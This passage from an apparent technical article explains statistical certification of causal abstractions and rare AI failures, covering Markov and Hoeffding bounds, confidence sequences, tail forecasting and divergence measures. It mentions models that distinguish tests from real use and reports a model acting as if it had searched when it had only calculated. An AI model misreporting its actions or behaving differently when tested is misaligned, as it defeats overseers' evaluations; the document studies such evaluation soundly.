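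Markov's inequality gives the best possible bound when only the mean error is known. In the addition example, it bounds the probability of an error of 10 by 4.5/10 = 0.45, which is the exact probability. The bound is also exact for the detector. Knowing the mean of the squared error can help, because the same argument gives Pr(D ≥ β) ≤ (mean of D²)/β². If the reef model's mean squared error is 0.02, the bound falls from 6.7% to about 0.9%.

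*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses the squared version to guarantee a minimum interchange intervention accuracy. The method simplifies a network by replacing some of its units with simpler mechanisms. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, known as a logit, and chooses the highest. The original and simplified networks can choose different answers only if the original's top score leads the runner-up by 2ε or less, or if some score in the simplified network is off by at least ε. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the expected squared error, taking the worst score in each case, is 0.01. By Markov's inequality, some score is off by at least ε in at most 0.01/0.5², or 4%, of cases. If the lead is 1 or less in 3% of cases, the networks disagree in at most 7%, so the accuracy is at least 93%.

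All these bounds depend on the true average error, which in practice researchers have to estimate from a sample of interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this estimation problem.

Großmann's point that rare failures add up applies to any such bound. In a billion uses on random inputs, the detector produces an unsafe output about 950 times on average. In a million independent uses, the chance of at least one unsafe output is about 61%. The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure probability, as long as each input follows the stated distribution. The uses don't have to be independent for this to hold.

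### When use differs from testing

Suppose that in deployment no case is more than Λ times as likely as it was in testing. If P(u) is the probability of case u in testing and Q(u) its probability in deployment, then Q(u) ≤ Λ · P(u) for every u, and

mean error in deployment = Σ_u Q(u) · D(u) ≤ Λ · Σ_u P(u) · D(u) = Λ · (mean error in testing)

The same argument works for tail probabilities. If Λ is 10, the detector's mean error in deployment is at most about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶.

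The bound is often loose. The image classifier from the first section has an error rate of 6% on a test set with 900 cats and 100 dogs. If deployment reverses the proportions, dogs become nine times as likely, so Λ is 9 and the bound is 54%. The actual error rate is 14%.

For long texts, Λ can be very large even when the probability of each word changes only slightly. Suppose that, given the preceding text, each word is at most 1.1 times as likely in deployment as in testing. For a 100-word input, Λ can then be as large as 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so a mean error of one in a million gives a bound of about 1.4%. If deployment includes any input that had probability zero in testing, no finite Λ exists. Work on distributionally robust abstraction uses other limits on how much a distribution can change.

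This problem arises in safety testing when a model can reliably tell a test from real use. Most deployment inputs must then be of a kind that rarely or never occurs in testing, so Λ is very large or infinite.

The bound is useless against an adversary who chooses the input. If someone always types u* into the detector, the deployment distribution puts all its probability on that input. Λ is then 2^20, and the bound on the mean error is 2^20 × 2^-20 = 1, which the error can't exceed anyway. In general, an adversary who knows the worst input can raise the mean error to the worst-case error. The average is still somewhat useful against an attacker who can only guess, because a thousand random guesses have about a 0.1% chance of hitting u*, but an attacker who can inspect the detector can find u* without guessing.

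The ratio Λ accounts for changes in the mix of cases but assumes that the system itself stays the same. A network with fixed weights meets this assumption, but other systems often don't. A respiratory therapy tested in city hospitals may work differently in a rural region with other patients and cleaner air. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, treat the two populations as causal models that differ in known mechanisms. They use the error of the best approximate map between the models to calculate an interval that contains the true effect for every change within a stated set.

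### Bounding the average with a training score

Researchers usually propose a high-level model and then measure its error. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead learn the high-level model from low-level measurements and prove that a good training score limits its average error. Each high-level variable is a factor that summarises some low-level variables and influences others. The training score is the average log-probability that the learned model gives to the low-level data under the training interventions.

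The proof compares two values of each factor, one computed from the real low-level state and one from running the high-level model. These differ because the high-level model has to use predicted low-level values in place of real ones. Each prediction has an error of its own, called a residual, and also inherits errors from earlier factors. Let L limit how strongly a factor responds to its low-level inputs, and ℓ how strongly a low-level variable responds to the factors (both are Lipschitz constants). Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b²,

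squared error of a factor ≤ 2L² · Σ [ squared residual + ℓ² · (squared errors of earlier factors) ]

where the sum runs over the factor's low-level inputs. The causal graph has no loops, so anyone who applies this inequality repeatedly eventually reaches factors with no predecessors, and only residuals remain. The learned model assumes Gaussian noise, which makes the log-probability a constant minus a weighted sum of squared residuals. A higher score therefore means smaller residuals and a smaller bound on the error.

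The constant in the bound can be very large. For five factors in a chain, each linked to the next by a single low-level variable, the total squared error is at most 62 times the total squared residual if L and ℓ are both 1. If both are 2, the multiplier is over 8 million. Random noise in the low-level system also counts as residual, so in a noisy system the bound stays above zero even if the learned equations are perfect. The theorem limits an average over the training interventions, so a claim about deployment still needs a value for Λ.

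Saulus and colleagues tried the method on five small networks trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and learned three factors from each network's 96 activations. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker. It scored 0.32 on a more general measure of dependence, while irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. Saulus and colleagues note that a weak match may mean the network solves the problem in some other way, for instance with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

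### Abstractions of rare events

An average gives a rare event very little weight, even when that event is the accident a safety claim is about. In *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, Haghighat and Janzing (2026) build the abstraction around one rare target event. Each high-level variable records only whether something happened, such as a temperature passing a threshold.

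They first have to define what it means to make such an event happen or to prevent it. Setting a temperature just below the threshold counts as preventing the event, although the effects are almost the same as setting it just above. They draw the low-level value at random from its usual distribution, given that the event did or did not occur. This choice of intervention distribution reflects typical ways for the event to come about, so it offers little protection against somebody who picks an unusual one.

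Their accuracy measure is

r = 1 − max over interventions of KL(real distribution ‖ model's distribution) / (−log of the target's probability)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which an outcome's log-probability is higher under the real distribution than under the model's. The denominator grows as the target gets rarer, so the same divergence reduces accuracy less. An accuracy of 1 means a perfect match under every intervention on the high-level events.

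One of Haghighat and Janzing's examples, which involves a fair coin and a switch, shows why the interventions matter. The switch is always on when the coin shows tails and is on with a tiny probability δ when it shows heads. A failure occurs if the coin shows heads and the switch is on, which has probability δ/2. Forcing the switch on raises the probability of failure to 1/2. A simpler model leaves out the coin and takes its probabilities from normal operation. It reproduces the observed frequencies of the switch and the failure exactly, but it predicts a failure probability of only δ/(1 + δ) when the switch is forced on. If δ is one in a million, the predicted probability is about one in a million, while the true probability is one half. The model's accuracy is about 0.57, which seems high for an error of that size. Restoring the coin raises the accuracy to 1.

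The measure gives very different results for similar models of the detector. The model that predicts Y = 0 with certainty has an accuracy of minus infinity, because it gives probability zero to something that can happen. If it instead gave an unsafe output a probability of one in a billion, it would still understate the real rate almost a thousandfold, but its accuracy would be about 0.9999996. The accuracy is so high because the divergence is an average, and the unsafe output has almost no weight in it under normal operation. The measure would reveal the error if the high-level model included T and an experimenter could force T to 1. A model that still gave the unsafe output a one-in-a-billion chance would then have an accuracy of about −0.5.

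## What a finite sample of interventions can certify

The average error in a sample of inputs and interventions depends partly on chance. A certificate must therefore include an upper bound on the true average error and a stated confidence that the bound is correct.

### Fixing the number of runs in advance

Suppose each run produces a score between 0 and 1, such as 0 if the two models agree and 1 if they don't. Let θ be the true mean score and θ̂ the mean over n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample:

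Pr(|θ̂ − θ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the interval

θ̂ ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

which contains θ with probability at least 1 − δ. The only assumption about the scores is that they lie between 0 and 1. For 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.01, n has to be 18,445. If the models disagree in 3% of those runs, the true disagreement rate is at most 4%, with 95% confidence. A half-width of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs.

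In the reef example, a mean temperature error of 0.1 degrees limited the probability of excessive heat stress to 6.7%. If the 0.1 is only an average over 10,000 runs, and no error can exceed 5 degrees, the half-width is 5 × 0.0136, or 0.068 degrees. The true mean could then be as high as 0.168, which raises the limit to 11.2%. Scoring the dangerous event directly is usually better: each run scores 1 if its error is above 1.5 degrees and 0 otherwise. If 1% of the 10,000 runs score 1, the true rate is at most about 2.4%, and Markov's inequality isn't needed.

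This certifies an average over interventions as well as inputs. To certify Beckers and colleagues' maximum over interventions, a researcher has to test each of the K allowed interventions separately and allot each test δ/K of the error probability. Dividing δ this way makes each sample only slightly larger, because the required sample size depends logarithmically on δ, but collecting K separate samples soon becomes impractical as K grows.

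### Checking the results early

Hoeffding's interval is valid only if the researcher chooses n before seeing any results. People often look after 100 runs, then after 500, and stop when the result seems good enough. Each look is another chance to get a misleading interval, and a rule such as "stop once fidelity is certainly above 90%" makes stopping more likely when the estimate is too high by chance. With ordinary 95% intervals based on the normal distribution, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one wrong interval from 5% to about 19%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in online experiments, where companies watch the results as visitors arrive.

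Their solution is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval C_n after every run and limits the chance that any of them is wrong:

- ordinary intervals: for every n, Pr(θ is in C_n) ≥ 1 − δ
- confidence sequence: Pr(for every n, θ is in C_n) ≥ 1 − δ

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the difference is that "for every n" is now inside the probability. If all the intervals contain θ, so does the one the researcher stops at, whatever the reason for stopping.

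One way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n runs gets δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, and so at most δ. This widens the intervals. After 10,000 runs the half-width is 0.034 instead of 0.014, and a half-width of 0.01 takes about 139,000 runs instead of 18,445. Howard and colleagues also construct tighter sequences, one of which is at most twice as wide as the ordinary normal interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to stop a benchmark early, once the estimated score is accurate enough.

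### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee applies these tools to explanations of neural networks. The evaluator first declares a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to certify is

θ = the mean of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

For a high-level model, Y measures disagreement with the network, and fidelity is 1 − θ. If Y can only be 0 or 1 and the interventions are interchange interventions, fidelity is the interchange intervention accuracy defined in the previous section.

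For a circuit, Y measures recovery. The evaluator runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with the circuit's activations copied from the clean run. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that comes back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), cut off at 0 and 1

Hoeffding's bound is wasteful when the scores hardly vary, because it allows for the largest variation possible. Asiaee therefore also uses a method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To test whether the true mean could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each run on whether the score will be above or below m. After n runs the capital is

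K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

where the gambler chooses each λ from earlier results. If m is the true mean, every bet is fair, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching a capital of 1/δ to δ. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out any m for which the capital reaches 20. The remaining values of m form the confidence sequence.

Asiaee limits the size of λ to one half, which sets a minimum number of runs. Suppose two models always agree, and the gambler bets against a disagreement rate of 10%. At the largest bet, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 runs. The betting rule starts at zero and takes a few runs to reach the largest bet, so the actual minimum is 64. Asiaee got this number when comparing a network with itself.

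The first experiments use a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Asiaee simplified its second hidden layer, which has 512 units, in several ways. Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least, and soft intervention merges units using learned formulas. An interchange intervention then swapped each retained unit's value, with probability p, for its value on another image. With p = 0.1 and 256 units retained, certifying 90% fidelity at 95% confidence took the following numbers of runs:

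| Simplified network | Estimated fidelity | Runs with betting | Runs with Hoeffding sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Soft intervention | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Random pruning | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |
| No simplification (512 units) | 1.000 | 64 | 889 |

Variance-based pruning matched the minimum, so the pruned network must have agreed with the original in all 64 runs. Certifying 95% fidelity for this network took 252 runs with the betting method and 6,888 with Hoeffding's inequality.

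With p = 0.5, no simplified network reached 90%. Variance-based pruning still did best, but its estimated fidelity fell from 0.990 to 0.689, though only the number of units the evaluator swapped at once had changed. Fidelity at this setting also depended on the score. In one comparison, it was 0.674 when counting disagreements and 0.578 with a score based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the two confidence sequences did not overlap.

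Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. In each prompt, one person gives something to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. A circuit of 13 attention heads recovered an estimated 97.2% of the lost performance. The betting method certified 90% recovery in 102 runs and 95% in 357, while the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875 runs for 90% and could not certify 95% within 2,000.

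A circuit with only three of these heads recovered 96.4% and certified 90% in 110 runs. Both certificates are valid, but they can't show which circuit better explains how the model finds the name. Also, because scores are cut off at 0, a patch that makes the answer much worse than the corrupted run scores the same as one that does nothing, so a mean recovery of 97.2% is compatible with serious damage on up to 2.8% of prompts.

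### Searching for failures without biasing the estimate

If an evaluator finds a failure and then tests more interventions like it, a plain average over all runs can overstate the error under Π. Suppose one intervention makes up 1% of Π and always fails, while all the others succeed, so the true error is 1%. If the evaluator draws 70% of runs from Π and spends the other 30% on the failing intervention, it comes up in 30.7% of runs, and a plain average would give an error of 30.7%.

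Asiaee corrects this by multiplying each score by a weight, the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the distribution q that the evaluator actually uses. Here the weight of the suspicious intervention is 0.01/0.307, and 0.307 × (0.01/0.307) = 0.01, the true error. The same cancellation works in general:

Σ q(I) · [Π(I)/q(I)] · Y(I) = Σ Π(I) · Y(I)

The evaluator can change q after every run, but must choose it before seeing the next score. Very large weights would make the estimate unstable, so a fraction 1 − α of the sampling always comes from Π. This keeps q(I) at least (1 − α)Π(I) and every weight at most 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.43 when α is 0.3.

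The experiments give little reason to prefer adaptive sampling. Certifying 90% fidelity for the best pruned network took 131 runs with it and 64 without it. Asiaee considers it more useful for finding failures, and tested this by certifying that a network with about 55% fidelity had less than 70%. Ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 runs over five trials, compared with 118 for a sampler that learned from earlier failures and 201 for one with a fixed preference. But almost half the runs on this network were failures, so there was little to gain from searching for them. Adaptive sampling should help more when failures are rare and earlier results indicate where they are likely to be. Earlier results would not help with the detector from the first section, because its output on one input carries no information about which other input is u*.

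### How far the certificate reaches

To check the confidence sequences, Asiaee simulated 500 evaluations for each setting. In the harshest test, the evaluator looked at the interval every ten runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% of evaluations at a nominal confidence of 90%, in 96.6% at 95%, and in 99.2% at 99%. The main text gives only the overall range, from 0.930 to 1.000. The 0.930 comes from the 90% level, so it does not indicate a failure of the 95% guarantee. The Hoeffding intervals contained the true value every time, which suggests they are wider than necessary.

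The guarantee covers one claim that the researcher chose in advance. A researcher who tests 20 circuits, each at 95% confidence, has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong interval if the tests are independent, and the best-looking circuit may look best only by luck. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the 20 circuits keeps the chance of any wrong interval to at most 5%.

Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate for a given score and distribution, but does not establish that the explanation is right. If the score measures the wrong quantity, a more careful evaluation only estimates that quantity more precisely. If deployment inputs don't follow D, an engineer also needs a value for Λ.

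### The price of rare failures

For very rare failures, Hoeffding's interval is almost useless. A half-width of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion runs. A simpler calculation does much better when a test produces no failures at all. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when

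n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

A tester needs about n = 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The detector fails on one input in 1,048,576, so n is about 3.1 million. Trying every input once would take a third as many runs and be certain to find the failing input u*, but this is possible only because the detector has so few inputs.

If n runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because no patient has yet had a complication. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also rely on it when a side effect never appears in a trial. To show that p is at most 10%, the exact calculation requires 29 runs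 without a failure if the tester fixes the number in advance. Asiaee's betting method requires 64, but lets the tester stop at any time.

The rule requires a very large number of test runs at the scale of modern AI services. To show with 95% confidence that a system will fail less than once per billion uses on average, testers need about three billion runs without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tester recognises a failure the first time it appears. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) make the weaker assumption that an audit reliably notices a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times. They also allow for up to ten new kinds, so a 5% error divided among them leaves 0.5% for each. For the chance of fewer than ten appearances to be this low, a kind of misbehaviour must have an expected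 count of about 20 in the sample. The detectable rate is therefore about 20/n instead of 3/n, or one in 35,000 with 700,000 conversations. They also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Forecasting can reduce the number of runs needed if rare failures have more common near misses. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.01% will probably look safe in a test, but its probability still gives information about how bad the worst queries might be.

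Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions these top scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line and extend it. Suppose −log p is 10 for the worst query in 100 and 5 for the worst in 1,000. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.5 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.25 for the worst in 100,000. The four corresponding probabilities are 0.005%, 0.7%, 8% and 29%, so a test of 1,000 queries in which the behaviour rarely appeared would predict a serious problem at 100,000.

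Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to compute, rather than the probability of harmful answers in general.

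The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, that users don't adapt their queries to the model, and that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude. The extreme cases needed to check it further are missing from the data, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls such evaluation extremely difficult in practice. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that these forecasts can still be too low after safety training that reduces every score by the same factor, because the shape of the tail stays the same.

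The method also needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples with the same kind of weighting that Asiaee uses. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce comparable estimates, and 500 are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge that reliably recognises harm.

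Their results also show that the estimated risk depends heavily on the distribution of queries. Rewording one harmful request, without any attempt to trick the model, raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst case in the other 70%. But the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split can put rewordings of the same request in both, so this is a much easier test than forecasting a real deployment.

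Williams and colleagues forecast how often misbehaviour will occur, without extrapolating to failures absent from the sample. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. Across three releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a bigger sample would not fix. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better on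 most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

None of these forecasts would work for the detector. Its elicitation probability is 1 on u* and 0 on every other input, so a sample of 1,000 inputs will almost certainly give only zeros. The score −log(−log p) is undefined when p is 0, so there is no line to extrapolate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion from a network's internal activations, which requires assumptions about how those activations are distributed.

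## Divergences between distributions and information lost

The measures so far compare two models one run at a time, which is too strict for random systems. Two perfect models of a fair coin, each with its own source of randomness, disagree on about half of all tosses. A better test compares how often each result occurs, which requires a distance between probability distributions.

### Four distances, one detector

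Fix an intervention. Let P be the real distribution over high-level states, which comes from running the low-level model and applying τ, and let Q be the distribution that the high-level model predicts. Total variation is the simplest way to compare them:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_s |P(s) − Q(s)|

This equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares log-probabilities instead:

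KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_s P(s) · ln( P(s) / Q(s) )

With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat. With base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL(P ‖ Q) usually differs from KL(Q ‖ P), and it is infinite if P gives a positive probability to a state that Q rules out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

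JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is a metric, and in bits it never exceeds 1.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the states are. If we think of probability as sand, it is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other:

W(P, Q) = min over pairings of the mean of d(s, s′)

A pairing is any joint distribution in which s follows P and s′ follows Q.

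For the detector, P gives the unsafe output a probability of 1/2^20, and Q gives it zero. The distances are:

| Measure | Value for the detector | What a small value limits |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | the error in the probability of any event |
| KL, real to high-level | infinite | the real probability of events that the model makes rare |
| KL, high-level to real | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats | the same, usually less tightly |
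| Jensen–Shannon distance | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ (in bits) | the same, and errors add along a chain of models |
| Wasserstein | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | the error in the average of any Lipschitz score |

If the high-level model gave the unsafe output a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, the infinite divergence would fall to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats. The Wasserstein value depends on how far apart we place the two outputs. If the distance between them is 1,000 units instead of 1, it rises to about 0.00095, while the other measures stay the same.

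All five measures are zero for a model that predicts the unsafe output on the wrong input, so they support only claims about how often outputs occur, as in the lamp example.

### From a small divergence to a bound on an event

Total variation gives a guarantee directly. If the high-level model gives an event probability q, the real probability is at most q + TV. A bound on KL divergence takes one more step, usually Pinsker's inequality:

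TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 )

Suppose the divergence from the real distribution to the high-level one is at most 0.0002 nats, and the high-level model gives an accident a probability of one in a million. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to √0.0001, or 0.01, so it guarantees only that the real probability of an accident is at most about 1%, which is 10,000 times the predicted value.

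A sharper bound uses the accident's predicted probability as well. Merging outcomes never increases KL divergence, so we can merge all the states into two, "accident" and "no accident". If p is the real probability of an accident and q the predicted one, then

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)

With q at one in a million and the right-hand side at 0.0002, the largest p that satisfies this inequality is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 16,000. Pinsker's inequality is much weaker because it also has to cover events with a probability near one half, where a divergence of 0.0002 nats does allow a change from 50% to 51%.

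Making the high-level model more confident does little to tighten the bound on p. If q falls to one in a billion, the bound falls only to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With q that small, the divergence would still have to be below 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats to bring the bound down to one in a million.

The same merging argument works with the reverse divergence. If KL(Q ‖ P) is at most 0.0002 nats, the accident's probability is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴. When q is zero, the argument gives p ≤ 1 − e^(−KL). For the detector, this bound equals the real failure rate, so the infinite value in the table does not rule out a guarantee. A Jensen–Shannon distance of d (in bits) gives p ≤ 2d² when q is zero.

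The Wasserstein distance suits claims about averages. If a danger score changes by at most λ per unit of distance, its averages under P and Q differ by at most λW. To bound the chance of exceeding a limit c, take the best pairing of real and predicted states. A real score can be above c only if its predicted partner's score is above c − m or the two states are more than m/λ apart. By Markov's inequality,

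P(score > c) ≤ Q(score > c − m) + λW/m

In the reef example, a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 degrees gives the same 6.7% as a mean error of 0.1 degrees. The Wasserstein distance is never larger than the mean error, because running both models on the same contexts gives one of the possible pairings of their outputs.

### Errors that add along a chain

When modellers simplify in stages, the overall KL divergence can be large even if the divergence at each stage is small. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature, each with settings from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes one air conditioner's influence, and the second removes the other's. With both machines set to 100, the two steps have KL divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence from the original model to the final one is 1.52. The original model puts the temperature above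 its lowest value in 39% of cases, while the final model's equations put it there in only about 1.2%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but the divergence of 1.52 fits the larger figure.) Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the divergence at each of two steps can be arbitrarily small while the overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures the gap between the two routes. The error is the largest such distance over all high-level interventions. Each high-level intervention has a stated distribution over the low-level ways to carry it out.

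Errors of this kind add because of the triangle inequality, which every metric satisfies, and because processing two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart. To see why the second property holds, suppose a fair coin decides whether you receive a sample from P or from Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits of information the sample gives about the coin flip, and a summary of the sample can't contain more of that information than the sample does.

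Summarising therefore never increases a distance, so the earlier bound for a chain of worst-case errors, β + kα, holds here with k = 1. In the air-conditioner example, the two steps have distances of 0.2 and 0.22, and the distance between the first and last models is 0.37, which is below the bound of 0.42.

Suppose the coin decides whether a player sees a result from the real system or from the model, and the player then states a probability that it is real. Under a suitable logarithmic scoring rule, the player's best possible average score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the detector, this score is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ bits, because the player almost always sees a safe output and learns almost nothing about where it came from.

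However, the square root loosens the bound on rare events when errors add up over several steps. Suppose each of ten steps introduces an error as large as the detector's. The distances add up to 0.0069, so the bound p ≤ 2d² on the probability of an unsafe output is 100 times as large as for one step. Total variation also satisfies the triangle inequality and never grows under processing, so its errors add too, but its bound is only ten times as large. Rischel and Weichwald note that their theory works for any distance with the required properties. For a claim about a rare accident, total variation is the better choice.

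In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) use a low-level model with three yes-or-no variables: environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer. Their high-level model drops stress. In the low-level model, forcing people not to smoke gives a 12% chance of cancer, and forcing them to smoke gives 62%. A high-level model with the same two percentages has an error of zero. Another, with 20% and 70%, has an error of about 0.077 (with natural logarithms), which comes from the non-smokers. The same calculation for smokers gives about 0.060, although both predictions are off by 8 percentage points. Knowing only the 0.077, a reader could use Pinsker's inequality to conclude that neither prediction is off by more than 11 points.

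Zennaro and colleagues want a computer to search for the abstraction with the smallest error, but mapping every low-level state to one high-level state is a trivial solution, because the two routes then always agree. They therefore add a penalty for lost information. They rebuild a low-level distribution from the high-level one, dividing each high-level state's probability evenly among the low-level states that map to it, and measure the Jensen–Shannon distance to the original. The exact smoking model has an information loss of about 0.44, all from dropping the environment. A safety claim also rules out the trivial solution, because it requires a high-level state from which we can compute the danger score.

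### Abstractions that hold for nearby distributions

All these distances depend on the distribution of contexts. The ratio Λ from the section on average error cannot bound a change in that distribution that adds new contexts. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* bounds the change by Wasserstein distance instead, which allows new contexts if they are rare or close to old ones.

The method starts from samples of the exogenous variables in both models and considers every distribution within a chosen radius ε of them. The radius is in 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the smallest mean squared distance between paired points. The method then looks for the linear abstraction map whose error, averaged over interventions, is smallest under the worst of these distributions. Setting ε to zero means trusting the samples completely. As ε grows without limit, the requirement approaches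 Beckers and Halpern's, which covers every distribution.

One theorem bounds the error throughout the ball. For a single intervention and a linear map T,

root-mean-square error ≤ error on the samples + ε_h + ‖T‖ · ε_ℓ

where ε_ℓ and ε_h are the radii for the low-level and high-level contexts, and ‖T‖ is the most that T can stretch a distance. The proof is the triangle inequality. Shifting the low-level samples by ε_ℓ moves their summaries by at most ‖T‖ · ε_ℓ, and shifting the high-level samples moves the predictions by at most ε_h. The calculation shifts each variable's noise but holds its predicted part fixed, so it leaves out the effect of one variable's noise on later variables.

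In the reef example, a mean squared error of 0.02 gave an upper bound of 0.9% on the chance of excessive heat stress. If the low-level readings can shift by 0.1 degrees and the map never stretches distances, the mean squared error can rise to (0.141 + 0.1)², or 0.058, which raises this bound to 2.6%.

Choosing the radius is harder. A second theorem gives a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, if extreme values are rare enough. But the radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d the number of variables. With six variables, halving the radius takes 64 times as many samples. The radius also accounts only for sampling error, so an engineer still has to estimate how far conditions of use may drift.

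The experiments compared the method with a version whose radius was zero. When noise corrupted every test sample, the average error on colour images of handwritten digits fell from about 22,200 to 215 with the radius from the theorem, and to 48 with the best-performing radius. On data from battery manufacturing, the error fell much less, from 320 to 297 and 268 respectively, with standard deviations of around 150. Without corruption, the zero-radius version did slightly better on the linear simulations.

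Even a small ball can contain distributions on which the detector fails far more often. If the most distant inputs are one unit apart, a radius of 0.01 lets an adversary move at least one ten-thousandth of the probability onto u*. The unsafe output then occurs about 100 times as often as in testing. If that failure rate is acceptable, the guarantee holds for every distribution in the ball.

### Natural latents

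Some definitions of abstraction start from information instead of from a high-level model that somebody proposes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concept must also be present, perhaps in another form, in another agent's model. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent variable, which is a variable that appears in the model but not in the data. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

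- mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone

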